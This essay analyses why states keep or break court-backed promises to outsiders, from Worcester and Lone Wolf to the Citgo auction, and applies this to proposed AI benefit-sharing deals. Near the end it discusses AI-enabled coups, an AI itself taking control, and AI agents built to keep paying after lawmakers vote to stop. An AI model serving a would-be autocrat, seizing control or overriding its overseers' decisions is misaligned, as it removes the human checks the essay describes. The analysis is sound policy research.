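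Even full obedience to the 1832 order would have freed only two men. It would not have stopped the federal government from making a new treaty, as it did in 1835 with a small faction of the Cherokee. The treaty gave up all the Nation's land in the east, and the Senate approved it by one vote more than the required two-thirds. In 1838 the US Army rounded up almost all the remaining Cherokee and marched them to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

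### Money in place of land

After 1832 the Court increasingly deferred to Congress. In an 1867 treaty, the United States promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that nobody could take any of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale of more than two million acres. Many signers said interpreters had misled them, and the government's own count later fell short of three-quarters. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900.

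Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* in January 1903, the government had already distributed much of the land to settlers by lottery. The Court held that Congress could break treaties with Native American nations and that judges had to presume it had acted in good faith. It said that tribes who felt wronged should complain to Congress. Most of their members could not vote in congressional elections, since Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924.

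The Sioux eventually won more than Lone Wolf had. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for them and contained the same three-quarters rule. After prospectors found gold there, Congress cut off the food rations it owed the Sioux until they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress took the land by statute in 1877.

The Sioux could not sue over this until 1920, when Congress waived sovereign immunity for their claim. They lost in 1942. In 1978 Congress told the Court of Claims to hear the case again as if it had never ruled, and two years later the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus interest. The Court had presumed in *Lone Wolf* that Congress acted in good faith, but this time it refused to, and it held by 8 votes to 1 that Congress had taken the land without fair payment.

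The award did not include the land, because Congress may take property if it pays for it. Simple interest at 5 per cent over 103 years brought the total to about $105 million, while compound interest would have made it about $2.6 billion. The Sioux refused the money because accepting it would have ended their claim to the Black Hills. The government has kept the money in trust, and it has grown to more than $1 billion.

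In a count of rulings, the Sioux case would appear as full compliance, because the United States made available every dollar the Court awarded. But the Sioux could sue only when Congress let them, and the Court awarded them money instead of the promised land, based on the land's price a century earlier. Holders of the broken gold promises also found in the 1930s that a court could recognize a promise yet decide it was worth much less than they thought.

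### Why a later law beats a treaty

The rule in *Lone Wolf* is harsh, but treaties with foreign countries have a similar weakness in American courts. The US constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes supreme law and does not rank them. If they conflict, judges apply the later one. They try to read a statute so that it fits an earlier treaty, but if Congress has clearly chosen to depart from the treaty, they apply the statute. Under international law, the United States still owes the other country what it promised, but nobody can enforce that obligation in an American court. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), the Supreme Court wrote that enforcement of a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments which are parties to it".

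Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer, had lived in San Francisco for about 12 years when he left to visit China in 1887. An 1880 treaty let labourers like him come and go freely, and he carried an official certificate entitling him to return. On 1 October 1888, while he was sailing back, Congress cancelled all such certificates. He reached San Francisco a week later, and officials would not let him land. In 1889 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the new law.

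Some countries, including France and the Netherlands, have constitutions that rank treaties above ordinary statutes. Their parliaments can't cancel a treaty promise to foreigners just by passing a later law, although they can still withdraw from the treaty or amend the constitution.

A party that wins a case under a treaty may be unable to enforce the ruling, even if Congress has never contradicted the treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners because police had not told them they could ask their consulate for help. The ICJ ordered American courts to review the convictions and sentences.

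President George W. Bush disagreed with the ruling but told state courts to follow it. Texas refused. One of the 51, José Medellín, was on death row there for his part in the murder of two teenage girls. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that ICJ judgments are not automatically binding law in American courts, and that the president alone could not make them binding. Congress could have done so by statute but did not. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the ICJ had ordered a delay. Oklahoma's governor, however, had commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 in 2004, partly because of the ICJ's ruling.

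In 1832, Jackson did not want Georgia to obey a ruling from his own Supreme Court. In this case, Bush wanted Texas to obey a foreign ruling, but the Supreme Court said he could not force the state to do so. Both times, the outsiders lost to a state government whose voters did not want to give way.

### Nicaragua's judgment against the United States

The UN Charter provides one way to enforce an ICJ judgment. If a state disobeys, the winner can go to the Security Council, where the United States and four other countries each have a veto. In *Medellín* the Supreme Court treated this as evidence that the United States had never agreed to automatic enforcement at home.

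In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in 1984 its agents laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Since 1946 the United States had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so other states that had done the same could sue it without getting its consent for each case. Three days before Nicaragua sued over the mines and the support for the Contras, the US government announced that this acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The ICJ held that the United States was bound by its promise to give six months' notice, and agreed to hear the case.

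The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985. That October it gave notice that it was withdrawing from the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction altogether. In June 1986 the ICJ ruled that the mining and the support for the Contras were unlawful and that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras the same year. In October 1986 Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the ruling. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

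The mining had already ended in the spring of 1984 after an outcry in Congress, so American politicians did more to stop it than the judges in The Hague. Nicaragua continued to press for reparations until 1990, when it elected a new government that wanted good relations with Washington and needed American aid. The new government had nothing comparable to withhold from the United States, and it dropped the claim in 1991.

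### Argentina and the New York banks

A private creditor who sues a foreign state has to overcome sovereign immunity twice, because it protects the state both from being sued and from having its property seized. Most countries now let people sue foreign states over commercial dealings, and states that borrow abroad usually waive immunity in the bond contract, since lenders would otherwise charge more. The rules on seizing property are stricter. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a creditor can generally take only property in the United States that the foreign state uses for business. Creditors cannot take embassies, warships or most central bank reserves.

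In 1935 Congress could shut bondholders out of court because it controlled the US government's immunity in American courts. A foreign state that borrows under New York law has no such power, because it cannot change the rules a New York judge applies.

Argentina had waived its immunity on many of the bonds it defaulted on in 2001. It offered holders new bonds worth about a third as much, and by 2010 the owners of about 93 per cent of the debt had accepted. NML Capital, part of the American hedge fund Elliott, refused. It had bought many of its bonds cheaply after the crisis began. NML won judgments in New York but found almost nothing it could seize. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release because warships are immune. Argentina also kept much of its foreign reserves at the Bank for International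 Settlements, where Swiss law protected them from creditors.

Thomas Griesa, the judge in New York, then found a way to make Argentina pay without seizing anything. Argentina had promised in the old bonds to treat their holders equally with its other creditors. In 2012 he ruled that Argentina could not pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid NML and its fellow plaintiffs in full. He applied the order to the banks that passed on the payments, and they had too much to lose in New York to ignore him.

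The Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2014. Later that month Argentina sent $539 million to the Bank of New York Mellon for the holders of the new bonds, but the bank could not pass it on. On 30 July Argentina defaulted for the second time in 13 years, although it had the money and wanted to pay. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's government passed a law to route the payments through Buenos Aires instead, and Griesa found Argentina in contempt.

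The government still did not give in. Mauricio Macri, who wanted Argentina to borrow abroad again, won the next presidential election and took office in December 2015. In February 2016 his government agreed to pay NML and three other large funds about $4.65 billion. Griesa lifted his order that April, after Argentina had sold $16.5 billion of new bonds, partly to pay the settlements. An election changed Argentina's policy, as in Hungary, but Argentines were voting in a country that could not borrow normally until it paid.

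### Crystallex and the sale of Citgo's parent

Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, owns Citgo, an American refiner, through a Delaware company called PDV Holding. In 2011 Venezuela expropriated a gold mine from Crystallex, a Canadian company, and in 2016 arbitrators awarded Crystallex $1.2 billion. A US court confirmed the award in 2017, so Crystallex could look for Venezuelan property to seize in the United States.

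Companies owned by a state are not normally liable for its debts. But in 2018 Judge Leonard Stark held that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so completely that the two counted as one, which is called an alter ego finding. Diario Las Américas' *¿Venezuela está a punto de perder a CITGO en los tribunales?* quotes a Venezuelan lawyer who attributes the finding to successive governments, including the opposition's rival one, using the company for politics and finance. The ruling let Crystallex pursue PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding. Other creditors joined in, and the court organized an auction.

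In November 2025 Stark approved a $5.9 billion bid from Amber Energy, owned by Elliott, the hedge fund that had fought Argentina in court. The creditors claim about $19 billion, so the price would cover less than a third of that. Delcy Rodríguez, then Venezuela's vice-president, called the process "fraudulent", according to TRT World's *Venezuela denounces US-authorised 'forced sale' of Citgo parent company*.

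The sale also needs a licence from the US Treasury, because US sanctions cover Venezuelan state property. American forces captured Maduro within weeks of Stark's decision, and the US government later recognized Rodríguez as Venezuela's legitimate authority. The US government had to choose between paying creditors, some of them American, and letting a government it was working with keep its best foreign asset. BIC Magazine's *Citgo struggles with long-term direction as sale process remains frozen*, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters in February 2026, described the State Department as one of the main obstacles to the sale. The Treasury, Commerce and Energy departments reportedly supported it.

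The creditors kept winning in court. On 27 October 2026 an appeals court upheld PDVSA bonds secured on just over half of Citgo's shares. The bondholders had already made a deal with Amber. Another appeals court heard the challenge to the sale that month but had not ruled by the end of November. The law firm Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) reports that the executive branch has repeatedly declined to tell the judges its position. If the sale doesn't close by April 2027, Amber's deal with the bondholders will lapse.

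The delay has also changed what the creditors are competing for. Citgo earned $2.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On 30 November, Gold Reserve, a mining company and creditor, offered $12.13 billion and asked the court to reopen the auction, according to The Rio Times' *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (2026). Its offer would cover almost two-thirds of the claims.

Crystallex has an arbitration award and a judge willing to sell a valuable asset to pay it, but ten years after the award it is still waiting for the Treasury's approval. In 2018 the Treasury gave the bondholders permission to claim their shares, but The Rio Times' *US Delays Bondholder Seizure of Citgo* (2026) reports that the Treasury has repeatedly postponed the date since 2019, most recently to 18 December 2026. A creditor can seize a state's assets abroad only if the government of the country where they are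 held allows it, and that government may have other plans for them.

### Do courts at home have more power?

Staton and Moore (2011) argue in *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics* that when a national court rules against its own state, it needs that state's cooperation, just as an international court does. For disputes between private people, they accept the common view that national courts are strong because the state enforces their rulings, while international courts are weak because no world government enforces theirs.

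They cite the US response to the Nicaragua ruling and Bavaria's response to the crucifix ruling as evidence that states disobey both kinds of court. They also think a German government would probably find it harder to ignore the EU's court than Venezuela's president would find it to ignore his own country's courts. But they concede that nobody had collected the data needed to properly compare how often states obey each kind.

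Compliance rates would not settle the question anyway, because of a selection problem: they count only the violations that lead to adverse rulings. In *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, Carrubba and Gabel (2013) imagine a government that breaks international rules 90 times. Potential plaintiffs see that most cases are hopeless and bring only ten. The court avoids ruling against the government in four of those, and the government obeys five of the six rulings against it. Its compliance rate is 83 per cent, although it got away with 85 of its 90 violations.

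Worcester's case supports Staton and Moore. The US Supreme Court had clear domestic authority over Georgia, but it got less compliance from the state than a New York trial judge eventually got from a foreign country, Argentina. In *Medellín*, the US Supreme Court did not enforce an international court's ruling, so strong domestic courts did not help the outsider there either.

But they play down one difference between the two kinds of court. Karen Alter, whom they quote, points out that citizens may believe their government when it calls an international ruling unsound, but few want it to claim a right to ignore its own courts. Trump's government gave up its emergency tariffs within days of losing in the Supreme Court. No recent president has complied so readily with an ICJ judgment, though Bush came closest when he tried to get Texas to obey one.

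The difference Alter describes matters most when voters care about the winner. Cherokee, Nicaraguan and Mexican winners could expect little support from the American public, so it mattered little whether they won in Washington or The Hague. To get a ruling obeyed, they needed something they could seize or withhold themselves.

A foreign state can sometimes use trade to put pressure on a government that loses a case. The World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot make a government change an unlawful policy, but it can authorize the winner to retaliate. Brazil won a WTO case against US cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators authorized about $830 million in retaliation for 2010. Brazil then listed the American goods on which it would raise tariffs. In April 2010, just before the tariffs were due, the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to help Brazilian cotton farmers. In 2014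 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute.

The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda also beat the United States at the WTO, in a case about online gambling. Arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year. More than a decade later, Antigua still had no settlement. Both Brazil and Antigua had sound WTO rulings, but Brazil's market was large enough for American exporters to complain to Congress about losing it.

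Trade also helps explain why governments so often obey the EU's court. In *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration*, Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz argue that a government is more likely to respect the court if it gains a lot from the common market, and less likely to obey a particular ruling if obeying would be damaging at home. They found broad support for this argument in disputes over farm imports, equal pensions for men and women, and governments' liability for breaking EU law. The EU could also collect fines from Poland and Hungary because it was already sending them money.

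| Winner | What it could seize or withhold | Where it was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee Nation, through Worcester | Almost nothing | – | Missionaries pardoned, Nation removed |
| Sioux | Nothing, but Congress had allowed the suit | – | US offered money, Sioux refused it |
| Mexico | Little that it was willing to use | – | Texas executed Medellín |
| Nicaragua | Nothing | – | Claim dropped in 1991 |
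| Antigua and Barbuda | Protection for a small amount of US intellectual property | Antigua and Barbuda | No settlement after more than a decade |
| Brazil | Access to a large market | Brazil | US paid a share of the authorized amount |
| NML and other funds | Argentina's payments to other creditors | New York banks | Settled in 2016 |
| Crystallex | Shares in Citgo's parent | Delaware | Sale approved but not completed |

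These cases are well known, not randomly sampled, and most of the defendants who gave in were also weaker than the United States. Argentina and Venezuela had payments and property in a country that neither could pressure. No winner in the table seized anything from the United States. Brazil was the only foreign winner that got the United States to pay, and it did so by threatening to withhold trade.

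The amount a winner can collect therefore depends less on the size of the award than on how much the state would lose by refusing to pay. Suppose a court awards an outsider 100, and the outsider can impose a loss of 30 on a state that does not pay. A government that cares only about money would pay up to 30 to settle. If it later moves its assets home or stops needing the outsider's market, and the loss falls to 5, it will pay no more than 5, even though the award is still 100.

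## Court-backed promises of AI gains to states that fall behind

A state far ahead in AI might lose very little by refusing to pay foreigners, but its promises would also matter most to them. A government that expects a rival to keep all the gains from advanced AI has reasons to try to catch up by neglecting safety, to steal the rival's models or even to attack its data centres. Those reasons would be weaker if it trusted the rival to share the gains.

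Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, argue that credible promises would make losing the race seem less harmful. Suppose a lagging state has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs it 10. Racing is then worth 10 on average. If the leader offers it 15 to stay out, the lagging state should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to pay. If the offer were 30, a one-third likelihood would be enough.

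The risk to the leader also depends on what it shares. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology narrows the gap between the two states and tempts the lagging one to compete harder. Sharing money carries less of this risk, although the recipient could spend it on computer chips.

### What the proposals offer and who would enforce them

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most optimistic argument for sharing. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. By "Paretotopian" he means a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. In his 2024 article of the same name, he values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts the same.

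If two states start with 1 unit of resources each, AI might raise their total from 2 units to 2,000. Counting each tenfold increase in a state's resources as a gain of 1, a state that gets half the total gains 3, and a state that gets 90 per cent gains about 3.26. The extra 0.26 does not justify much risk of war. If trying to take 90 per cent might start a conflict that left the state with its original 1 unit, accepting half would be better once the chance of conflict exceeded about 8 per cent.

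Drexler admits that logarithms alone do not prove his point, because moving from a half share to 90 per cent is worth the same 0.26 without any growth. He adds that people judge future wealth from where they stand now, and that his argument requires them to face, in effect, a single decision about a large expansion. A promise of yearly payments splits that decision into many small ones. Each year the leader already has its gains and only has to decide whether to make that year's payment, perhaps long after the danger of war has passed. In the article, Drexler proposes no way to enforce the division of the gains.

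*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a promise by companies instead of states. An AI company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The paper argues that American corporate law allows this. A binding contract would let someone sue the company, but a legislature could override the contract, as Congress did with private gold clauses in 1933.

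Companies can also change their minds. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) mentions a related idea, a "Windfall Trust" that would hold a percentage of AI returns for everyone alive.

Dennis and colleagues consider how governments could share the gains from AI with other countries, such as by taxing AI profits and increasing foreign aid, paying into a global fund, or having a public body buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its promise, which would leave countries that had planned on the money more vulnerable than before. They conclude that such arrangements will probably need ways to hold the leading state to its commitments.

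No state appears to have made a binding promise to share its AI revenue. The national pledges that Dennis and colleagues list are much weaker. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes "shared benefits" as a principle, and an American partnership pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries. Neither gave recipients a right to sue. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper from Oxford, finds that the world lacks systematic ways to spread AI fairly while managing its risks.

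Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Under its draft treaty, a group of countries led by the United States would develop AGI together. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally between them and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, a country with 1 per cent of their combined population would get about $780 million of every $1 trillion in profits.

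To stay in good standing, a country outside the project must get permission to train very large AI models and must not attack members. The members decide who qualifies, and they need a two-thirds majority of votes to decide how to enforce the treaty. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block any enforcement against itself. The draft has no court to which a country could appeal.

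Forethought relies on physical safeguards instead. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding members could use "kill switches" to shut the data centres down. Each founding member would also hold an encrypted part of the model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI system work. But the founders would be rich allies and countries that supply chipmaking technology, so most recipients would have no kill switch.

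Other proposals also do more to make recipients keep their commitments than to make the leader share its gains. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one in which an international organization would certify states that met safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This might stop a lagging state from cheating, but losing certification would hurt a leader less if it needed little from its trading partners.

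In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) would let foreign governments and citizens buy shares in the AI companies, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would commit not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom would ideally put these commitments into laws and treaties, though he thinks informal pledges would be better than nothing.

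His plan gives foreign states several means of enforcement. They could vote their shares or use whatever remedies a treaty provided. If an AI company were a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission in its charter, they could also sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory, or several countries together could switch off hardware in the United States.

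In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction. He accepts that investors could reasonably fear expropriation, because AI companies might earn enormous profits while voters blamed them for mass unemployment. Poor countries would also need money to buy shares, although Bostrom suggests charities and governments could buy some for them.

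### A promise made in 2027 and broken in 2037

In one hypothetical case, the leading state passes a law in 2027 giving other states 5 per cent of its companies' AI revenue and the right to sue in its courts if the money does not arrive. By 2037 that revenue has reached $10 trillion a year, so the government owes $500 billion a year. If the state has 350 million people, a politician could offer each of them more than $1,400 a year by cancelling the payments. No government has faced this choice, so the rest of this account is inference from the earlier cases, mainly the American ones.

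The government might start by evading the law. If AI designs, builds and sells a car, ministers could count the proceeds as AI revenue or as car sales. Moving 60 per cent of the $10 trillion into other categories would cut the payment to $200 billion. Few voters would follow the accounting, and most of those who did would gain from it. Germany's parties kept a version of their unconstitutional bonus under similar conditions.

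Repealing the 2027 law would be more honest and almost as easy. American courts normally treat a statute as a policy that a later legislature may change, unless it clearly creates a contract. The recipients could argue that the 2027 law was a contract, like a government bond. Even if they proved it, they might win as little as John Perry did in 1935. A judge could reason that cheap AI products had already left them better off than in 2027, so the breach had caused them no loss.

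If the recipients seemed likely to win, the legislature could withdraw its consent to be sued, as Congress did after *Perry*. The new law might give them a few months to bring claims, which would make it look fairer but would not protect any payment due after that.

Packing the court would be riskier for the government because its own citizens and companies depend on the same judges, and members of its own party might resist, as some did in 1937. But the government would need to pack the court only if the judges refused to accept both the repeal and the loss of jurisdiction. American judges have usually accepted later statutes that broke promises to outsiders, as they did in Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock and Chae Chan Ping v. United States.

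Suppose the judges did resist and ordered the treasury to pay the full $500 billion. The treasury could still refuse, and the recipients could then collect only as much as their retaliation could cost the leader. If their combined trade measures could cost the leader $50 billion a year, the recipients would get at most a tenth of what they were owed.

### Why patience would not save the promise

The earlier illustration of restraint between political parties also applies to this promise. In that model, restraint lasts only if

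(1 − r) ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × [(1 − p)c − p(1 − r)]

The two players are now states. In each period, leading is worth 1 to a state that keeps all the gains and r to a state that shares them. Falling behind is worth c to a state that receives its share and 0 to one that does not. Today's leader has probability p of being ahead in any later period, and d still measures patience.

With the earlier values of r = 0.8 and c = 0.4, and a 95 per cent chance that the leader stays ahead, the expression in the second pair of square brackets is −0.17. The right side is −0.68 when d is 0.8, and about −16.8 when the leader is much more patient and d is 0.99. Patience makes a breach more attractive because a patient leader gives more weight to the later payments it would avoid. As p approaches 1, the expression in brackets approaches −0.2, the full cost of sharing in each period, and no degree of patience can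 make the leader keep its promise.

Using Drexler's logarithms makes the result less bleak. In his example of growth from 2 units to 2,000, suppose the leader gives the other state 10 per cent of the total. If having everything is worth 1, the leader's remaining share is worth about 0.986 and the other state's share about 0.70. The right side then stays positive until p passes about 0.98. A leader with even a small chance of falling behind would therefore have reason to give up so little value to keep its promise, provided it expected the next leader to do the same.

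However, governments do not seem to treat foreign payments this way. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. The target is 0.7 per cent of national income, a tiny sacrifice on a logarithmic scale. Aid is not a debt, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that governments will not make a payment just because it costs them little.

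Parties inside the leading state may still alternate in office, which would give them a reason to keep courts independent but would not by itself protect payments to foreigners. Even if the state had a 99 per cent chance of staying ahead, each party might have only a 50 per cent chance of governing, so both would want independent courts to protect them from each other. Both parties could still vote to cancel the payments, and independent judges would then apply the repeal faithfully. Alternation would help the recipients only if one of the parties wanted to keep paying them.

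Another reply is that the leader's own investors need the same courts. If the government cancels one promise, people who lend it money or build factories may wonder whether it will break its promises to them. The gold-clause cases weaken this reply too, since the US Treasury kept borrowing easily after it broke its promise. Investors may also see a gift to foreign governments as different from their own property. If AI companies could finance their own growth, the leader would have even less reason to worry about outside investors.

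The recipients have more hope if the promises are made before either side has won. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American AI models are around seven months ahead of China's, a lead that may not last. While the outcome is uncertain, two rivals could each promise to share if they win. With p at 0.5 and the original values, the right side of the inequality is 0.4, so each has a good reason to keep such a bargain. But p changes once one of them has won. Uncertainty can explain why a state would sign the agreement, but not why it would pay in 2037, unless it had already given up something it could not take back.

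### When AI systems carry out the orders

A government that breaks a promise still needs people to stop the payments, defend the decision in court and keep the losing side away from the money, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants today, and argue that advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to a single leader. Soldiers could then no longer restrain the leader by refusing to fire on a crowd.

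A small group could use AI to seize power, but elected leaders could also use it to dismantle checks and balances. Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, an interview with Davidson, discusses this danger. Courts would be especially vulnerable. If an AI system ran the treasury's payments and took orders only from the president, there would be no cautious official for a judge to threaten with contempt.

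A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a leader who seizes power this way has to trust the AI, which is risky because he can no longer easily use people to control it. A prudent leader might therefore keep human officials in important posts. But the risk would do little to restrain a reckless leader, and states waiting for payment would be no better off if the AI itself took control.

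The earlier cases also suggest that human refusal to carry out orders gives outsiders limited protection. Officials carried out the removal of the Cherokee, and nobody turned back the planes to El Salvador. In Warsaw, the police followed the court that their own minister recognized. Senators did more than civil servants to stop Roosevelt's court-packing plan, and AI would not automatically replace senators. Losing human officials would matter most if a leader gave clearly illegal orders, but a government with a legislative majority has little need to give them.

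Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause report, has worked on a possible remedy. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), he and his co-authors argue that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, should obey their users only within the law when they work in high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, even from the head of the government.

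Such agents could make a court more powerful. If a judge ordered the treasury to pay the recipients and the president told it to ignore the judge, a law-following payment system would obey the court at once, because it would have no career to protect or pardon to hope for. But after the legislature repealed the 2027 law, the same system would stop paying just as promptly, so it would protect the promise only while the promise remained law.

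It may also be unclear what the law is. In Poland, an AI agent would have to choose between rival courts, as officials there do. Whoever trained the agent would greatly influence that choice. A lagging state would need to inspect the leader's government systems to know what they would do, and the leader would probably refuse on security grounds.

A designer could instead build an AI agent that kept making the payments even if the legislature later voted to stop them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses AI agents as commitment devices, which make a promise believable by carrying it out automatically. It warns that they can also remove any way out of a crisis and make extortion easier. For example, if a recipient used its payments to prepare an attack, the agent might keep paying. A legislature that could not stop the payments would also have given up control of a large part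 of its budget.

### Five ways to build the promise

The leading state could make its promise in a stronger form than the 2027 law. The table compares that law with four alternatives. The judgments in it are inferences from the cases in the last column, none of which involved AI revenue.

| Design | Who could break it | What breaking it would cost the leader | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A legislative majority | Probably little | American gold bonds |
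| Constitutional clause | A majority large enough to amend the constitution, or a government that captures the court | A long political fight, unless one party already has the votes | Hungary, Poland |
| Treaty with arbitration | The legislature or the government | Whatever trade and assets the recipients can reach | Nicaragua, Brazil |
| Assets held abroad | The host country, perhaps under pressure from the leader | The assets | Argentina, Citgo |
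| Ownership stakes transferred in advance | A government willing to seize, freeze or heavily tax them | Damage to other investors, and perhaps foreign lawsuits | Crystallex's gold mine |

A constitutional clause would stop a legislature from simply repealing the promise. In the United States, however, 38 states would have to approve it, and it is hard to imagine them voting to send a permanent share of the country's revenue abroad. A clause also gives little protection if one party can amend the constitution alone, as has happened in Hungary. Even where amendment is difficult, a captured court could read "AI revenue" so narrowly that the recipients got almost nothing.

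Under a treaty with arbitration, arbitrators whom the leader had not appointed would decide how much it owed. The leader's legislature could still pass a conflicting law, and American courts would apply that law over the older treaty. The treaty would therefore need to specify what the recipients may do if the leader does not pay. If it let all the recipients suspend trade benefits together, small states such as Antigua would share in the bargaining power of large ones such as Brazil. Such a treaty would become less useful if AI let the leader make most of what it now imports.

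A creditor usually has to act to seize a debtor's property, but if the leader's assets are held abroad, the leader would have to act to get them back. The value of these assets has to keep up with the value of the promise. Suppose the leader owes 10 a year indefinitely and values each year's payment at 90 per cent of the one before. Stopping now would save it 100. If it had left only 30 abroad as security, it would gain 70 by forfeiting the security and no longer paying.

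The choice of host country matters as much as the amount of assets held there, as Crystallex's wait for the US Treasury's permission shows. A small host might not dare to release the assets to the recipients if the leader objected, and a leader with a decisive military advantage might take them.

Data centres would make particularly poor security over ten years. Chips become outdated quickly, so the leader could build newer data centres at home and leave the old ones to its creditors. Kill switches in the leader's own data centres have a similar weakness, since recipients would have to make sure nobody removed them or moved the work to other machines. Bostrom would require several countries to act together to use the switches, which reduces the danger that one of them uses its switch for blackmail but also means that a single unpaid state could do nothing without allies.

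Ownership stakes differ from the other designs because the recipients would already have what the leader promised them. The leading state could buy shares in its AI companies while the race was still open and give them to other states or to a fund acting for them. The shares would be cheaper then than after the companies had won. Dividends would arrive without a yearly vote, so a hostile government that wanted to withhold them would have to seize the shares, tax them or force their owners to sell. Bostrom expects rich and powerful citizens who own the same shares to oppose such measures.

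That protection is incomplete because a government can single out foreign owners. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves while leaving most other investors alone. The US government already reviews foreign investments in sensitive companies and can block them. It could also let AI profits move to new companies in which the recipients had no shares. But shares have an advantage over a right to sue because their owner can sell them. If the terms of the transfer allowed it, a recipient that saw relations with the leader worsening could exchange part of its stake for other property before the leader broke its word.
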